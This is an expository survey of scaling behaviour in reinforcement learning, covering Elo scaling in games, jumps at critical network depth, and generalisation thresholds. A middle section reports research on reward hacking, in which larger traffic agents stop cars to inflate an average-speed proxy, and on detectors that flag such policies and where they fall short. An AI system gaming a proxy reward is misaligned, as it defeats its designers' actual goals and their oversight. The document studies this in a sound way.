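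In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Elo to study Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a rhombic board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and uses a network to guide a search through future moves. He saved about 2,800 copies of the networks during training and had them play 1,024 matches per pairing. On each board, the best Elo at a given amount of compute was flat at first, then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play.

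Before starting, Jones wondered whether performance would show "spikes", which might mean that a network had reached some key insight. Performance changed smoothly instead, though he warned that this might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

The fitted curve has a corner where the first flat stretch ends. Someone who had trained only small agents on the 9×9 board would have seen a flat line and no hint of the climb. But the compute needed to reach the corner, where agents first improve on random play, grew about fourfold with each step up in board size. Curves fitted on smaller boards predicted those on larger ones well, and the error shrank as Jones added more boards to the fit. The climb was therefore much easier to forecast from easier versions of the task than from earlier points on the same curve.

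*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) extended this to Connect Four and Pentago, with six seeds for each setting. When compute was plentiful, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. At that rate, a network ten times larger gains about 350 Elo points and should score about 88% against the smaller one. The trend held until the agents approached perfect play. To check that it did not depend on agents rating one another, Neumann and Gros built opponents of graded strength from a perfect Connect Four solver, rated the agents again using only games involving these opponents, and found almost the same exponent.

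They also tried a prediction loss, the kind of score that works for language models. They used the solver to label a set of Connect Four positions and measured how well each network predicted the outcome. This loss barely changed with network size, falling a little and then rising, while the Elo of the same agents climbed steadily. So even perfect labels don't provide a loss that improves smoothly with network size here.

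A rating can keep rising steadily while the win rate barely changes. Suppose an agent's strength rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 while a fixed opponent stays at 1. Its expected score against that opponent goes from 91% to 99% to 99.9%. The second increase adds less than one percentage point to the expected score, but as many Elo points as the first. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) use this contrast in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* to ask whether cheap AI models will catch up with expensive ones. If compute spending on the expensive models keeps growing exponentially, the gap in win rate eventually closes because no win rate can exceed 100%, but the gap in strength persists. They conclude that choosing a metric is a substantive decision that implies a view about why the capability matters.

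Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent cycles like rock-paper-scissors. It also assumes that A's advantage over C is the sum of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo would predict from the first two results that A beats C only 57% of the time. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, and the fitted ratings change if near-copies of one agent join the pool. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that Elo can rank players wrongly even when there are no cycles, and *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that many real collections of game results depart significantly from the Bradley–Terry model. A scaling study can still be useful despite these faults, but a smooth Elo curve is partly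 a product of the fitted model.

### Elo without an opponent

In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to single-player games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents on StarPilot and Craftax and rated them through simulated contests. Every agent played the same 1,024 levels of each game, which were reserved for evaluation. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won that level, and equal returns counted as half a win each. The team fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the win rates of all pairs to give each agent an Elo score, then subtracted the score of a random policy so that random play had an Elo of zero.

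An agent gets the same credit for outscoring another on a level by 1 point as by 15, so StarPilot's bonus can no longer stretch part of the scale. But the relative value of achievements still matters. If one agent collects many easy achievements and another a few hard ones, the 1, 3, 5 or 8 points that Craftax awards for each achievement determine which agent wins the level.

The agents learned with A2C, an algorithm in which the network both chooses actions and estimates future reward. Bad settings can make a large network look worse than a small one, so the team first worked out how the best learning rate and batch size changed with compute. In a Craftax test with a training budget of $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the predicted settings gave a return of 63.46, compared with 64.76 for the best settings found by search.

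For the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained networks of several widths at each of six budgets, with ten seeds per combination. In Craftax this made 56 combinations and 560 agents. At each budget they averaged over seeds in a way that limits the influence of extreme runs, drew a parabola through Elo against network size, and took its peak as the best achievable score. They then fitted a straight line to the five budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations. For Craftax it was

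$$\text{Elo} = 223.9\,\log_{10} C - 1987$$

and for StarPilot the slope was 241.0 points per tenfold increase in compute. The budget of $10^{18}$ served as a test. A further run at $10^{19}$, again with ten seeds, used only the network size that the team's formulas recommended. The predictions came out as follows:

| Game and compute | Predicted Elo | Achieved Elo | Error as a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
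| StarPilot, $10^{18}$ | 1151.5 | 1110.7 | +5.84% |
| Craftax, $10^{18}$ | 2043.0 | 2087.5 | −6.37% |
| StarPilot, $10^{19}$ | 1392.5 | 1312.3 | +11.34% |
| Craftax, $10^{19}$ | 2266.8 | 2185.9 | +11.44% |

An error of +5.84% means that an agent as strong as predicted would score 55.84%, rather than 50%, against the agent the team actually trained. These are good forecasts for runs 10 and 100 times larger than any in the fit, and they could have failed, unlike the straight line of intrinsic performance.

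There are signs that the curve was starting to bend. Both predictions at $10^{19}$ were about 80 points too high. In Craftax, the achieved Elo rose by only 98 points between $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$, less than half of the 224 that the line implies. Part of the shortfall may come from network size, since the team searched over sizes at $10^{18}$ but not at $10^{19}$. But even with only the recommended size counted at both budgets, the gain is just 123 points. Two budgets aren't enough to tell whether the curve is bending, but the shortfall is a reason not to extend the line to budgets 100 times larger.

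The test at $10^{18}$ was also not completely blind. The league contained the final agent of every run in the main experiment, including those at $10^{18}$, so contests against the test agents helped to set the ratings of the smaller agents in the fit. This wouldn't matter if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, but the ratings rely heavily on it. A Craftax rating of 2,087 implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1 of beating the random policy, which 1,024 levels cannot measure directly. The figure is inferred through a chain of intermediate agents, on the assumption that the advantage of each over the next adds up along the chain.

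Forecasts of average return were much less accurate than forecasts of Elo. In StarPilot, a straight line of return against the logarithm of compute fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, it didn't fit even the small runs, and the error at $10^{18}$ was very large. This is good evidence that Elo is more predictable than return on this kind of plot, but it doesn't show that return is unpredictable, because Zheng and colleagues fitted only straight lines to it. A curve with a bend or a ceiling might have done better, though fitting one reliably would have required more than five points.

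The run at $10^{19}$ also set a record, scoring 54.0% on Craftax. Zheng and colleagues credit the best earlier result, 20.6%, to *transformerXL_PPO_JAX* (Hamon, 2024), a transformer agent that reached the game's third floor. The new agents trained on 135 billion frames, or environment steps, compared with 4 billion for the earlier one. A chart of published scores would show a leap of 33 percentage points, but on the Elo scale the same run fell short of its forecast. The leap mostly reflects the absence of earlier published Craftax agents trained at anything like this scale.

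### Larger networks that play worse

Scaling curves can change direction even when performance is measured in Elo. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds. Elo rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. This fall is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as scale increases. Oware agents with other training settings achieved higher ratings, so the agents had not reached perfect play.

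Neumann and Gros had already seen the break in Oware in 2022. They then suspected the input format, because their network received the Oware board as whole numbers and the boards of the other games as zeros and ones. They later explained the break by which positions the agents see most. In Checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board as the game goes on, and many games therefore pass through the same few nearly empty positions. In Connect Four and Pentago, pieces fill the board, and the endings vary much more.

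Larger networks have room to learn more positions. In Oware, they predicted the outcome of late positions better than smaller networks, but early positions worse. Early positions matter more for winning, because a search can usually find the right move near the end without much help from the network. The largest Oware network improved on early positions and then got worse at them later in training, which suggests that it forgot some of what it had learned. This is a plausible account of the fall in Elo, but the evidence is mostly a correlation across four games. Neumann and Gros note that removing the late turns from the training data does not by itself solve the problem, so the late positions can't be the whole cause.

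The break also moves with the training settings. Only some settings produced it at these sizes, so the result does not establish that Oware has a critical network size. It does show that Elo can register an abrupt change of direction, which intrinsic performance could not do along its frontier.

A subtler irregularity appears in Craftax, where the best network size did not always grow with compute, contrary to the usual expectation. Zheng and colleagues compared two sizes at several compute budgets. The larger network did better at $10^{14}$ operations, the smaller one at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger one again at $10^{15}$.

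The rules of Craftax probably explain this. On most floors, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before the way to the next floor opens. On the first floor the way down is open from the start, but stone surrounds it, so getting there is harder than fighting. Up to $10^{14}$ operations, agents of both sizes improved mainly by fighting and rarely entered the dungeon below. At $3 \times 10^{14}$, they had learned to enter the dungeon and had largely stopped fighting on the way. They had replaced one skill with another, so they needed no extra capacity. The smaller network then had an advantage because it trains on more frames for the same compute.

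Zheng and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and connect it to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. The record of achievements, averaged over five seeds, fits their account. Keeping the first door locked until the agent has defeated eight enemies would test the explanation directly, because it would make the swap impossible. If the explanation is right, the larger network should then stay ahead at all three budgets.

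The swap is a better candidate for a change in kind than anything visible in the Elo line. The success rate for fighting falls while the success rate for entering the dungeon rises, as the agent switches from one to the other. The fitted law does not capture the swap because it begins just afterward, at $10^{15}$ operations.

### Scores that create jumps and scores that hide them

Evidence from games therefore partly supports both sides of the argument over metrics. In StarPilot, return can climb steeply while skill improves gradually. The same happens in a maze that rewards only complete success, because many small steps compound. A critic of emergence could reasonably ask for a different score before accepting either curve as evidence of a jump.

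Single-agent Elo would not always be the right replacement. It is calculated by comparing returns, so when the return is all-or-nothing, Elo shows the same plateau and climb. Suppose that in the ten-room maze, with a reward only at the exit, the agent's chance of clearing each room rises from 0.5 to 0.7. In a contest between the earlier and later agents, both fail on nearly every level, those levels count as ties, and the later agent leads by only about 9 Elo points. If the chance per room instead rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the lead is about 380 points.

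A score can just as easily hide a real jump. Suppose an agent's return on every level doubles between one checkpoint and the next, perhaps because it has discovered a new strategy. It will win all 1,024 levels against its earlier self. But an agent that gained a single point on every level would also win all 1,024, so these contests cannot distinguish a breakthrough from a marginal improvement. Intrinsic performance removes any jump along the frontier, however large. Its straight line follows from its definition, so it is not evidence that agents improve gradually.

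Researchers can turn any rising curve into a straight line by transforming the score, and can put a jump in any smooth curve by adding a pass mark. A smooth or jagged curve is therefore evidence about the agent only if there was a good reason to use that score in the first place.

Researchers should choose the score before looking at the curves, and should base the choice on the purpose of the measurement rather than on smoothness. If the question is whether a program can beat a particular champion, the win rate against that champion is the right score, even though it rises steeply and then saturates. If the question is how two training methods compare over a wide range of skill, a rating is more useful. Fogelson and colleagues note that some dangerous capabilities cause most of their harm once a model can perform a task reliably. A pass/fail score is appropriate for those capabilities because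 a jump in the score reflects a jump in potential harm.

Researchers have to apply the same discipline to how they collect and analyze scores. They can remove a jump by discarding early training, starting the fit at a higher budget, or smoothing the curve, and they can create one by testing too few sizes. Each choice may be sensible. Hilton and colleagues had good reasons to leave out the beginning of training because they wanted to measure exponents, but their results therefore have little bearing on whether agents improve suddenly during that period.

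Zheng and colleagues adopted Elo because return does not vary smoothly, which is a legitimate reason when planning large training runs. They acknowledge that Elo ranks agents within a closed league and has no direct meaning in terms of the task. Researchers cannot tell from a forecast of 2,267 points whether the agent will reach the fourth floor. To find out whether that ability arrives suddenly, they would have to specify it in advance, count how often agents reach the fourth floor at each budget, and report the result whether or not it shows a jump.

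## Experiments that vary network size

A scaling law usually describes the best network at each compute budget, so it doesn't show what happens when only the network grows. Testing that requires training separate agents at each size while keeping the task, the algorithm and the amount of experience the same. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated robots, varying depth, the number of layers that process the input one after another. Agents that learn from a short list of measurements, such as positions and joint angles, typically have 2 to 5 layers. The agents in this study had up to 1,024, and their scores often jumped at particular depths.

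### Learning from failed attempts

The agents learned by contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent receives a goal, such as a position in a maze, acts for an episode, and stores everything it did. Training then takes one moment from a stored episode, meaning a state and the action the agent took there, and picks a state that the agent reached later in the same episode. A network called the critic has to recognise this real outcome among states from other episodes. It converts the state and action into one list of numbers and each candidate outcome into another. The closer the two lists are, the higher the candidate's score $f$. With $K$ candidates, the loss is

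$$-\ln \frac{e^{f_{\text{real}}}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of a language model, with outcomes in place of tokens. With 512 candidates, a critic that gives every candidate equal probability has a loss of $\ln 512 = 6.2$, and one that gives the real outcome a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A second network, the actor, is the agent's policy and learns to choose actions that the critic scores as likely to lead to the commanded goal.

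Unlike the maze agent, which has a sparse reward, this agent can learn before its first success, because an attempt that ends in a dead end is still an example of how to reach that dead end.

Very deep networks are hard to train, so the team built them from blocks of four layers with a shortcut around each block. A block that receives $h$ outputs $h + F(h)$, so it only has to learn a correction to the output of earlier blocks. The critic has two parts, one for each list of numbers. In most of the experiments both parts had the same depth as the actor, so a "64-layer agent" usually has three 64-layer networks.

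The main comparison covers network depths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 in ten environments. The agent controls a robot arm that moves objects, a four-legged "ant" that runs through a maze, or a humanoid that walks to a target. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, spent near the goal.

| Task | Score at depth 4 | Score at depth 64 | Reported critical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Big Maze | 61 ± 20 | 441 ± 25 | 8 |
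| Humanoid | 12.6 ± 1.3 | 649 ± 19 | 16 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 159 ± 33 | 64 |

Wang and colleagues call the depth at which performance jumps the critical depth. The agents' behavior also changed with depth. A 4-layer humanoid agent fell over or threw itself at the target, while a 16-layer agent walked there upright. In the U-Maze, where a wall stands between the start and the goal, a 64-layer agent collapsed on the ground at the wall. A 256-layer agent folded forward and vaulted over it, and in other episodes sat on top of the wall and wriggled across. Performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the actor had to stay at 512 because the loss of deeper actors exploded early in training.

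These behaviours are good candidates for a change in kind, but in the U-Maze they don't coincide with the jump in score, which comes at 64 layers. The illustrated agent still fails at the wall at that depth, and the vaulting appears at 256 layers. Measurements of the critic give some further support for a change in kind. In a maze where the ant must first move away from the goal, the 4-layer critic rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, whereas the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the corridor.

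### How much the jumps depend on the measurements

Each depth in the main comparison is double the last, so the jump seen at 64 layers could have occurred at any depth from 36 to 64. Layers are added in blocks of four, which leaves seven untested depths between 32 and 64. With only five points on the plot, a smooth curve could look like a threshold. For example, if the score at depth $D$ were a fraction $1/(1 + (45/D)^4)$ of its maximum, it would be 2% of the maximum at 16 layers, 20% at 32 and 80% at 64. Finer measurements can't show whether the rise between 4 and 8 layers is gradual, because going from one block to two is the smallest step the design allows. The team also did not forecast the deeper agents' scores from the shallower ones, so the jumps may be steep but predictable.

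Time near the goal is a threshold score, and such scores exaggerate jumps, as the dispute over language models showed. An agent that always stops just outside the goal region scores zero. Travel time also distorts the score. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent that takes 900 steps to arrive can score at most 100, while one that takes 450 can score up to 550, so doubling an agent's speed multiplies its maximum score by more than five.

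In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) show how much the apparent benefit of a deeper network can depend on the score. They trained humanoids with a method that initially rewarded only a fast first arrival at the goal. As network depth increased from 4 to 32, the share of episodes in which the humanoid reached the goal rose from below 40% to 100%. Its time near the goal stayed negligible at every depth, because it lunged at the target and fell over.

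Wang and colleagues used five seeds per depth for their main results and three for most other experiments. If the ± values in the table are standard errors, like the error bars in the paper's figures, the U-Maze average of 159 ± 33 cannot come from one lucky run. One seed at 795 and four at zero would give the same average, but the standard error would be 159. With a standard error of 33, every seed must have scored at least about 27, roughly eight times the average at depth 4.

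The improvement on Humanoid Big Maze is much less certain. The score rose from 0.06 at depth 4 to 59 ± 21 for the deeper agent, which the paper lists as a 1,051-fold improvement. The ratio is this large mostly because the starting score is tiny. If that score were 0.10, one standard error higher, the improvement would be about 590-fold. With five seeds, a 95% interval for the deeper agent's mean runs from about 1 to 117.

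The paper tabulates the spread only for depths 4 and 64. This 16-fold difference in depth clearly matters in most of the tasks, but identifying a critical depth requires comparing neighbouring depths, such as 32 and 64 layers, and the paper shows those comparisons only in its plotted curves.

### Depth, width and data

Deeper networks also have more parameters and need more computation. On Humanoid, training took 1.5 hours at depth 4 and 11 hours at depth 64. To check whether size alone explains the gains, the team kept the depth at 4 and widened the layers from 256 to 2,048 units. Wider networks did better, but in all three environments tested, an 8-layer network with 256 units per layer beat the widest 4-layer one.

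The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth and with the square of width, though the paper reverses these two relationships. The 8-layer network therefore had about 1/32 as many parameters in its hidden layers as the network it beat. This is strong evidence that neither parameter count nor computation per step explains the gain from 4 to 8 layers in these three tasks. It doesn't settle the case of the U-Maze, which wasn't one of them. All the wide networks had 4 layers, so a wide 32-layer network might still succeed where a narrow one fails.

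Deeper networks may do better partly because they learn faster. On Humanoid, a 32-layer agent passed a score of 400 in about 15% fewer training steps than a 16-layer one. Agents of every depth trained for the same number of environment steps, so one that learned slowly could look incapable of the task, as in the maze example.

Deeper agents also collect better data. Wang and colleagues separated this effect from the network's capacity by having one agent gather all the experience while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. I suspect the loop between exploring and learning sharpens the jumps, since a slightly more capable network would explore a little further and then learn from what it found. On fixed datasets, where this loop is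 absent, the team found little benefit from depth. In two of three environments, performance fell drastically when depth increased from 4 to 64 layers.

### Thresholds that move

The studies that followed in 2026 found that greater network depth usually improves performance, and some found that performance jumps sharply at a critical depth. They also found that this critical depth changes with the training method.

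Survival Reinforcement Learning, for example, gives the critic a different question. For each future step $t$, the critic estimates the probability $h(t)$ that the agent reaches the goal at that step, given that it hasn't arrived before. The probability that it is still on its way after step $t$ is

$$S(t) = (1 - h(0))(1 - h(1)) \cdots (1 - h(t))$$

If $h$ is 1% at every step, this probability is about 37% after 100 steps. The policy learns to choose actions that make $S$ fall quickly. To stop the humanoid from lunging, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues counted an arrival only if the agent stayed near the goal for 32 steps in a row.

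In tests of this change with four seeds per setting, the humanoid began to succeed at depth 8, and the score on a task called Arm Binpick Hard jumped between depths 4 and 8. So steep jumps also occur without contrastive learning. But on Arm Push Easy, the new method was near its best score with 4 layers, while contrastive learning needed 16 to do comparably well. The earlier team supplied most of the contrastive results, so this comparison does not independently repeat the original experiments.

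In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) reran the older methods at seven depths from 1 to 64 layers, with four seeds each. They compared them with their own method, which trains the critic so that the distance between its two lists of numbers matches the time the agent takes to reach the goal. In all four ant mazes, their agents learned faster with a 4-layer critic than any of the older methods did with up to 64 layers. In the humanoid tasks, they needed eight layers to do so. Contrastive agents with eight layers reached the goal in 93% of episodes on Humanoid, although the original study had reported upright walking only at 16 layers, so reaching the goal and walking there upright evidently have different depth thresholds.

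One explanation for the falling, from *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan et al., 2026), is that contrastive learning ignores how much of the future a fall cuts off. Suppose one action leads to a fall after 20 more steps and another leads to 500 steps of stable walking. With the paper's discount of 0.99 per step, the first keeps $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$ of its discounted future and the second keeps more than 99%. Standard contrastive learning gives both examples equal weight, so an agent can learn to throw itself at the goal.

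Li and colleagues corrected for this and increased the time a 16-layer humanoid agent spent near the goal from 14 to 297 steps, without adding layers to the network that chooses its actions. They made the floor more slippery and the humanoid weaker, so their numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In their own depth study, however, corrected agents with 8 layers matched or beat uncorrected agents with 64 layers in every task.

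Smaller changes can also provide some of the benefits of extra depth. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) had contrastive agents choose short sequences of actions instead of single ones. This more than doubled the average time the agents spent near the goal across 11 tasks, without any extra layers. *ANCRe* (2026) changes only the shortcuts between layers, and reports that a 16-layer network can then match or surpass one four times as deep.

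A critical depth seems to be a property of a whole experiment, including the task, the algorithm, the wiring, the training budget and the score. A better loss function lowered it from 16 layers to 4, which could not happen if it were the minimum number of processing steps that the task requires. Extra depth helped most persistently in Humanoid U-Maze, where Bohlinger and Peters still saw a clear benefit from 64 layers and Li and colleagues saw gains up to 256. But a score that keeps rising from 64 to 256 to 1,024 layers looks more like continued improvement than a single threshold.

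There may still be a minimum depth. In a few humanoid settings with one or two layers, none of the four methods that Bohlinger and Peters compared learned anything. But networks that shallow can't contain a four-layer block, so they also lack the shortcuts that the deeper ones have.

### Larger policies and flawed rewards

An earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), examined what larger networks do when the reward is slightly wrong. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they train the agent on a substitute, called the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward at the expense of the true one. The study trained networks of different sizes on each of nine flawed proxies across four environments. The networks were small by current standards, some with only a handful of units.

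| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell with size | Called a phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
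| COVID policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid (video game) | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the best-known case, cars on a ramp try to merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

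Stopping a car on the ramp can raise the proxy reward, average speed, while lengthening the average commute. In a hypothetical example, nine cars are on a kilometre of highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed of the ten cars rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, but if the stopped car is still waiting after 300 seconds, the average commute is at least 66 seconds.

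Standing still is a simple policy that even a tiny network should be able to represent. The smaller networks probably didn't learn it because training didn't uncover the reward for stopping. If so, network size affects how likely training is to find the exploit, and different seeds at the same size could give different results.

Pan and colleagues changed width and depth together, which increased the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. They marked the sudden drops in true reward with dashed lines on their plots, but used no statistical test for a change point and gave no numerical criterion for "sudden". They also did not report how many seeds they used.

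With a single run per size, an apparent threshold can be due to chance. If size made no difference and each run had an even chance of learning to stop, the results for four sizes would still split cleanly, with the smaller networks merging and the larger ones stopping, 3 times in 16. With eight sizes, this would happen less than 3% of the time. The change in driving explains why speed and commute time rise together, which makes the traffic case more convincing than the curve alone would, but it doesn't establish that the change occurs at a particular network size.

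The four transitions also have limited variety, since three come from the traffic simulator. In the fourth, larger networks imposed social distancing earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because the researchers defined it to include the political harm of imposing rules before the public could see an outbreak. Someone who weighed that harm differently might consider the same policy an improvement.

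The results here also depend on whether the experiment varies network size or training time. In Riverraid, larger networks did not hack the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Yet when one agent trained on this reward for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

### Detecting the change without the true reward

The true reward may be rare or impossible to observe in practice, so Pan and colleagues proposed Polynomaly, a test in which a detector has to flag harmful policies without seeing their true reward. The detector gets one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that behaves acceptably, and has to judge other policies trained on the same task. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones. This left 74 policies across five tasks, 38 of them problematic.

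Each of the three detectors tested runs the unknown policy and measures, at regular intervals, how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. Two average these differences over the episode, using different formulas for the distance between probability distributions, and the third takes their range.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On the merging task with average speed as the proxy, the two averaging detectors scored 53% and 55%, and the third scored 71%.

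A second measure, the F-1 score, combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. On the traffic task with too small a penalty for lane changes on the merging road, all three detectors had a best F-1 of 0.824. Seven of the ten policies in that task are problematic, so flagging every policy gives exactly the same score:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.824$$

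The samples are too small to rank the detectors. In the COVID task, six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so changing the rank of one problematic policy can move the AUROC by as much as 17 percentage points. A more basic weakness is that the approach measures how far a policy departs from the trusted one, and a much better policy would also depart from it. The approach also doesn't predict a transition, because the detector can examine the larger policy only after it has been trained.

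A less demanding check would have helped in the merging example. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes per policy. It was usually positive, even in cases of reward hacking, so a positive correlation is little reassurance. The exception was the version with average speed, where the correlation was negative. A team that could measure commute times in even a few dozen episodes would have had reason to distrust that proxy.

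### New skill or new exploit

The humanoid's score jumped as it became better at what its designers wanted, whereas the traffic agent's reward jumped while commutes got longer. Someone who monitored only the rewarded quantity would have seen an improvement in both.

In one experiment, a humanoid that lunged at its goal had been trained with a reward for arriving quickly. With deeper networks it reached the goal more reliably, but it never stayed there any longer. This difference was noticed only because the experiment measured both arrival and time spent at the goal.

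Even the 256-layer agent's vault over the wall could count as either a new skill or reward hacking. Wang and colleagues treat it as a new skill because their score counts time near the goal, regardless of route. If the wall had represented a barrier that a real robot must not cross, the vault would have been reward hacking, and the 256-layer agent would have been worse than the one that collapsed in front of the wall.

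## Experiments that vary the range of training tasks

Experiments on network size mostly test an agent in the environment where it trained, so part of a high score may come from memory. Suppose the maze agent trains on 10 mazes and the first view of each one is different. The network can learn to recognise each maze and replay a stored list of moves. It will score perfectly on those 10 mazes but fail on an eleventh. With 10,000 training mazes it would need 10,000 lists, and at some point it becomes easier to learn what mazes have in common, such as how to back out of a dead end. Researchers test the agent on mazes it has never seen to tell memorising from generalising. The difference between its scores on training mazes and unseen mazes is called the generalisation gap.

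The main question is whether the score on unseen tasks climbs steadily as training tasks become more numerous or varied, or stays low and then jumps. A small gap between training and unseen scores is not enough by itself to show skill, since an agent that solves 3% of its training mazes and 3% of new ones has no gap and almost no skill.

### Thousands of game levels

The standard early experiment on agents comes from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the 16 Procgen games. For each game, the team trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with four seeds per setting, and measured their average return on unseen levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game. They began to generalise at around 500 levels, but closing the gap between performance on training and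 unseen levels took as many as 10,000. The improvement looks gradual because it is spread over a twentyfold increase in the number of levels, although averaging over four seeds could hide sharper changes in single runs.

Every agent trained for 200 million steps regardless of the number of levels, which allowed 2 million steps per level with 100 levels but only 2,000 with 100,000. Yet in many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels improved the score even on the training levels. If the agents were only memorising levels, adding more would have lowered that score. Cobbe and colleagues think the range of levels acts as an implicit curriculum.

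Training scores can overstate what an agent has learned. In one experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and moved on only after a success. They became competent at the first several levels, which would look like progress on a learning curve. But tests with the levels shuffled showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

A later study, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used more seeds, with 20 for each number of training tasks. It also reports consistent improvement on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks grows, for its own planning agents and a baseline but not for two rival methods.

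The number of tasks is a crude measure of their variety, however. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, varied three things separately. Their agents move around a grid and combine objects to make a goal object, and the team changed the number of floor plans, of object assignments, or of recipe structures. After training on one set of tasks, an agent continued on a new set, and the team calculated

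$$\Delta = S_{\text{start}}(\text{new set}) - S_{\text{end}}(\text{old set})$$

where $S$ is the success rate. A value near zero means that the agent lost nothing in the move. $\Delta$ approached zero as any of the three kinds of variety increased, with ten seeds for one learning algorithm and three for another. In a second environment, where the agent pushes objects by bumping into them, it went from about −0.95 with one object assignment to about −0.5 with 1,000.

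When agents trained on ten sets in a row, more variety within each set lowered their final success rate on the tenth. The rate was 0.94 with 16 floor plans and 16 recipe structures per set, and it fell through 0.89, 0.87 and 0.83 to 0.81 as both numbers grew to 256. At the highest variety, agents kept improving on the first set, from 0.77 to 0.93, without practising it again, but they barely got better at each new one. Larger networks and transformers showed the same pattern. The decline was as gradual as the earlier gains, and a researcher tracking only $\Delta$ would have missed it.

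### A threshold in image classifiers

The clearest threshold in the number of tasks comes from a study of image classifiers, which take no actions. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own fixed way and reassigned the labels, so that every 3 might count as a 7. The transformer saw a series of labelled examples from one task and had to label the next image. Improving from such examples without any change to the network's parameters is called in-context learning. The study scored it as accuracy on the last prediction in a series of 100 minus accuracy on the first.

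With few training tasks, the network memorised them all and classified even the first image correctly, so examples couldn't improve its accuracy. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, so its accuracy rose within a series, but only on tasks it had trained on. With at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks, it improved on unseen tasks too. Ten labels can be reassigned in $10!$ (about 3.6 million) ways even before any pixels are scrambled, so 8,192 tasks cover only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. A network trained only on digits could also learn to label photographs of clothing, reaching 62% accuracy after 99 examples, compared with 10% for guessing.

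To examine the last transition more closely, Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller network with 32 seeds at each of several task counts. The final training losses were bimodal, with almost no runs between the two clusters. Runs with few tasks ended in a memorising cluster, runs with many ended in a generalising cluster, and around 6,000 tasks the outcome depended on the seed. Because the loss is continuous, pass/fail scoring can't have produced the clusters, but averaging over seeds could easily have hidden them. If 8, 16 and 24 of the 32 runs generalised at three successive task counts, the average loss would change smoothly even though no network was between the clusters.

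A threshold plausibly arises because memorising the training tasks gets harder for a network of fixed size as their number grows, while a general method of learning from examples works equally well for 6,000 tasks or 6 million. Above some number of tasks, the general method reaches a lower training loss than memorisation. Memorised answers are useless on unseen tasks, so the score on those tasks can jump when training switches from memorisation to the general method, even if the two have similar training losses.

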